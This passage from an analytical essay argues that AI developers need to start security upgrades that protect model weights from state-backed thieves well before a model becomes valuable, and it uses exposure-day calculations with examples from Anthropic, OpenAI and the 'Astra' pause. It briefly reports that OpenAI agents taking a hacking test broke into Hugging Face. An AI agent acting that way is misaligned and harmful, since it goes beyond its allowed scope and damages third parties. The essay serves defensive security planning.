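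| Length of upgrade | Attackers already inside (*d* = 0) | Li's first alleged probe (*d* = 14) | Texas university (*d* = 39) | Canadian company (*d* = 95) | First known North Korean attacks (*d* = 203) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 210 days | 210 | 196 | 171 | 115 | 7 |
| 365 days | 365 | 351 | 326 | 270 | 162 |
| 5 years | 1,825 | 1,811 | 1,786 | 1,730 | 1,622 |

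These figures are too pessimistic because they leave out any protection an upgrade gives before it is finished. Suppose the developer does the most useful work first and after 60 days can stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. With *d* = 39, the model is then fully exposed for 21 days and half exposed for 305, which is about as bad as 174 days of full exposure. The 60 days and the half are invented, but the order in which a developer does the work can matter almost as much as when it starts.

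The figures also don't account for a model's value to a thief falling over time. Open models have recently caught up with the best closed ones in about four months, so a thief would have only about 80 days, from day 39 to day 120, to steal a model better than any free one. But by then the developer would probably have a newer model that needed the same protection.

### How long an upgrade takes

One year is an illustrative guess, but not an excessive one. RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), based on which attackers a developer could probably stop. A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs. SL2 covers professionals looking for easy victims, SL3 covers criminal gangs and insiders, and SL4 covers the ordinary operations of leading state hackers. A developer at SL5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by one of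 the most capable states.

According to SecurityWeek, RAND's researchers estimated that some of the measures needed for the highest security level could take five years to deploy, including hardware that keeps weights encrypted but can still decrypt them to run the model. They also thought it was not yet feasible to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers.

Later plans for SL5 are somewhat faster. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published in March 2026, sets out 43 controls intended to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, roughly two to four years later. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, since developers have to plan these years ahead. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the same level. With any of these lead times, a developer that waited until a model was valuable before starting this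 work would be exposed for well over a year.

Anthropic has completed one smaller upgrade in public. On 15 October 2024, it described the security controls it planned for its ASL-3 standard, which included removing permanent access to model weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the following May with the release of Claude Opus 4, announced that the standard was in force. The two publications are seven months apart, and many of the controls were already in place at the time of the first, so *L* is at least seven months.

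Anthropic started this upgrade early, so *s* was negative. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need the protections, but the company expected that an upcoming model might. If Opus 4's value became visible on its release, the upgrade was ready about 39 days before attackers would be expected under the rule.

But ASL-3 is a much easier target than SL5. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the threats ASL-3 covers to exclude sophisticated insiders and any employee working for a foreign state. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger was many people using an unguarded one to make weapons. This reasoning is sensible for terrorism but much less suitable for espionage, where one recruited employee may be enough.

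### When the attackers are already inside

If hackers have working passwords at an AI developer before its model becomes valuable, *d* is zero or negative. If an intruder got in 100 days early, *d* = −100, and a one-year upgrade started on day 0 leaves 465 exposed days. During the first 100 days, the intruder can read email and learn how the company works, but the valuable model may not exist yet.

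The problem is even worse than this, because stolen passwords may still work after the upgrade. The rule works only if the upgrade removes existing intruders as well as stopping new ones.

The remedy is for the developer to search for intruders and replace credentials before its work becomes more valuable. The search should come first, because a hacker who is still reading the developer's email may collect the new passwords. Investigators also need to find out how the hacker got in, or the hacker may return the same way.

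Replacing credentials includes cancelling the digital keys that programs use, ending open login sessions and removing any devices that a hacker may have registered to generate login codes. The hackers at the European Medicines Agency reportedly registered such a device. The developer also has to do this for contractors and suppliers that can reach its systems.

This work has a short *L*, so a developer can repeat it for each important model. It should do so fairly close to when the model becomes valuable, because a reset doesn't protect against passwords stolen afterward. Better still, the developer can rely less on passwords. Under its 2024 plan, Anthropic would grant employees only temporary access to weights, after a colleague's approval and a check with a physical security device. A password stolen a year earlier would then be of little use for stealing a model.

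Anthropic has no public goal of searching for intruders before each major model, though it might well keep such a plan secret. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, includes having central records of all the company's critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and using AI to search them for security threats. These records would make an old intrusion easier to find.

A reset cannot recover knowledge that has already leaked. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the methods behind a model and identifies 44 ways to attack them. An employee can pass on some of a model's methods in a short conversation, and a visitor can learn others by looking at a screen.

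### What makes a model's value visible

Day 0 is hard to choose. The most obvious candidate is the developer's own announcement. Li allegedly probed companies within days of their press releases, which suggests that an announcement can attract attention quickly. Independent benchmark results may matter more to a careful buyer of intelligence, because companies have an interest in praising their own models. But these results often come out with the release or soon after, so using them instead would change day 0 only slightly.

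Hackers can arrive much earlier if a model leaks or is used internally before its announcement. Suppose a foreign service learns of a model from an employee 60 days before the announcement, and the service's hackers take 39 days to arrive. They arrive 21 days before the announcement, so a one-year upgrade that begins on announcement day leaves the model exposed for 386 days, instead of 326 if the service had learned of it that day.

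Safety rules can also bring day 0 forward. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. The analysis is useful to the public, but spies can also learn from it that the model exists and is worth having. But the company knows the disclosure is coming, so it can finish a password reset first.

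The safest choice for day 0 is the first day someone outside the small team building the model could learn what it can do. For a model with an obvious use in intelligence work, that is probably the start of wider internal testing. A developer can postpone an announcement until its security is ready, but it can't rely on secrecy for long if hundreds of employees are using the model.

### How developers tie security to capability

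The main AI developers have promised to strengthen security as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's original 2023 policy used what the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the model's weights.

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, is looser. Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or automate the work of large research teams. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and the company writes that it can't commit to following it alone. Its firmest promises to delay development apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. For example, it would delay such a model if it had clear evidence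 that no competitor would soon have one, and would stop once it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

SL4 is also one level below what RAND thought necessary against a state's top-priority operations. A model that could automate AI research might well be a top priority, so a determined state could still steal it from a developer that met the recommendation.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate large teams' research as soon as early 2027. Its broad effort to harden its systems against theft and tampering was already under way by 5 May 2026 and has a target date of 1 July 2027, so it should take at least 422 days. If a model capable of automating that research became visible on 1 January 2027 and attackers took 39 days to respond, Anthropic could meet its target and still be exposed for 142 days. Some of the improvements will presumably be ready earlier.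 Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time such a model arrives, but the examples it gives don't include the hardening effort.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI requires security controls for such a model while it is still in development. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI had not yet worked out what security a Critical model would need, and it promised to "halt further development" until it had. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

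The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches particular dangerous abilities to RAND's security levels. It recommends stronger security for models that could automate AI research than for models that could help someone make weapons.

All these policies share a weakness as schedules. A threshold sets the security a model needs, but if the developer starts work only when a model crosses it, *s* is zero at best. The developer has to start the upgrade once it expects a model to cross the threshold, as Anthropic did with ASL-3.

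### The Astra pause

In August 2026, OpenAI had to strengthen its security while a model was already approaching its highest threshold. The previous month, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access.

Astra, a model that had no part in that attack, raised the harder question. OpenAI had been testing Astra's hacking ability, and on the night of 6 August it concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and stronger encryption and protection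 for model weights.

The upgrade had started a little earlier. At a security conference that week, OpenAI staff said the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But much of the work remained. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a "significant number" of workloads were still on hold. It had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

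Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra had reached the Critical level, but at that point OpenAI had written only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level.

If 7 August is day 0 and the upgrade was ready on 28 August, OpenAI took 21 days and finished before day 39. That is impressively fast for a large company, but this reading is generous to OpenAI. The restart shows only that OpenAI considered the conditions for that run good enough. Some smaller experiments were still on hold in September, and OpenAI hasn't published a date on which it finished strengthening the protection of its weights. Employees and testers may also have known about Astra's abilities well before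 7 August.

Pausing work keeps a model from misbehaving during an experiment, which was one of OpenAI's main concerns, but the weights are still on a server where a thief can copy them. The case is therefore better evidence about how companies schedule security than about how well OpenAI could resist spies.

OpenAI released its first model with High cyber ability in February 2026, 160 to 187 days before it announced that Astra might be Critical. If it had started a one-year upgrade in February, the rule would still give 139 to 166 exposed days after Astra's abilities became public. Reaching High is a useful warning for work that takes a few months, but it comes too late for building a new data centre.

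OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had underscored "the urgency to bring safety and security up to model capabilities", Fortune reported, though it denied that the new measures were a direct reaction to the attack. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of that document dated from 2023, so OpenAI had had a Critical threshold for more than two years before it had to decide in detail what to do when a model reached it.

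### Is an early start worth it?

Some of the money spent on an early start may be wasted, because a developer could spend a year protecting a model that turns out to be mediocre. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, so running such a system a year before it is needed would be expensive.

Much of *L* is design, hiring, ordering hardware and testing, which cost far less than running the finished system every day. A developer can do this work early and leave the most expensive monitoring off until a model needs it. Good security also protects the next model, so the work is still useful if this year's model is mediocre.

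Another objection is that the 39 days come from one alleged intrusion at one university, which is too little evidence to justify an expensive programme. This would be a strong objection to using the rule for quick jobs. For a 30-day password reset, the difference between 14 and 39 days decides whether the developer can wait until day 0. For a one-year upgrade, the difference hardly matters, because the developer could safely start on day 0 only if the attackers took a whole year to arrive. If *d* were 95 days, as in the Canadian case, the developer would still be exposed for 270 days. With North Korea's 203 days, it would be exposed for 162.

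How long the security upgrade takes is therefore a much more important uncertainty than how fast attackers respond, and developers can measure it far more easily. Attackers may also move faster against AI developers than they did against vaccine researchers in 2020, because states were already interested in AI developers before the latest models, and Nevo expects AI to make less well-resourced attackers more capable.

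The hardest objection to answer is that security slows research. Scientists need to move data, try new software and share results, and isolated networks make all of this more difficult. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a project to build a small version of the company's research systems under extreme security and see how much productivity would be lost. The company moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September 2026 so it could put more people on its general security work. In May it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

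By October Anthropic was more optimistic. It had run real tasks in prototype environments and planned to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future", though it had done little on the accompanying physical security. It hasn't published how much slower the work was, which other developers would want to know.

A developer that slows down alone may also fall behind less careful competitors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes this argument against pausing unilaterally. The argument is weaker against slowing down to improve security, because a company that loses its weights gives a competitor the benefit of its research anyway. It still partly applies, because the company bears the whole slowdown while its country and customers share the benefit of preventing a theft. That is a good reason for governments to pay for some of the most expensive security work.

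Adding security late also slows research. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it had to stop work at short notice on a model it was about to release. A developer that spreads the same changes over a year can move its experiments to the new systems one group at a time while the others keep running.
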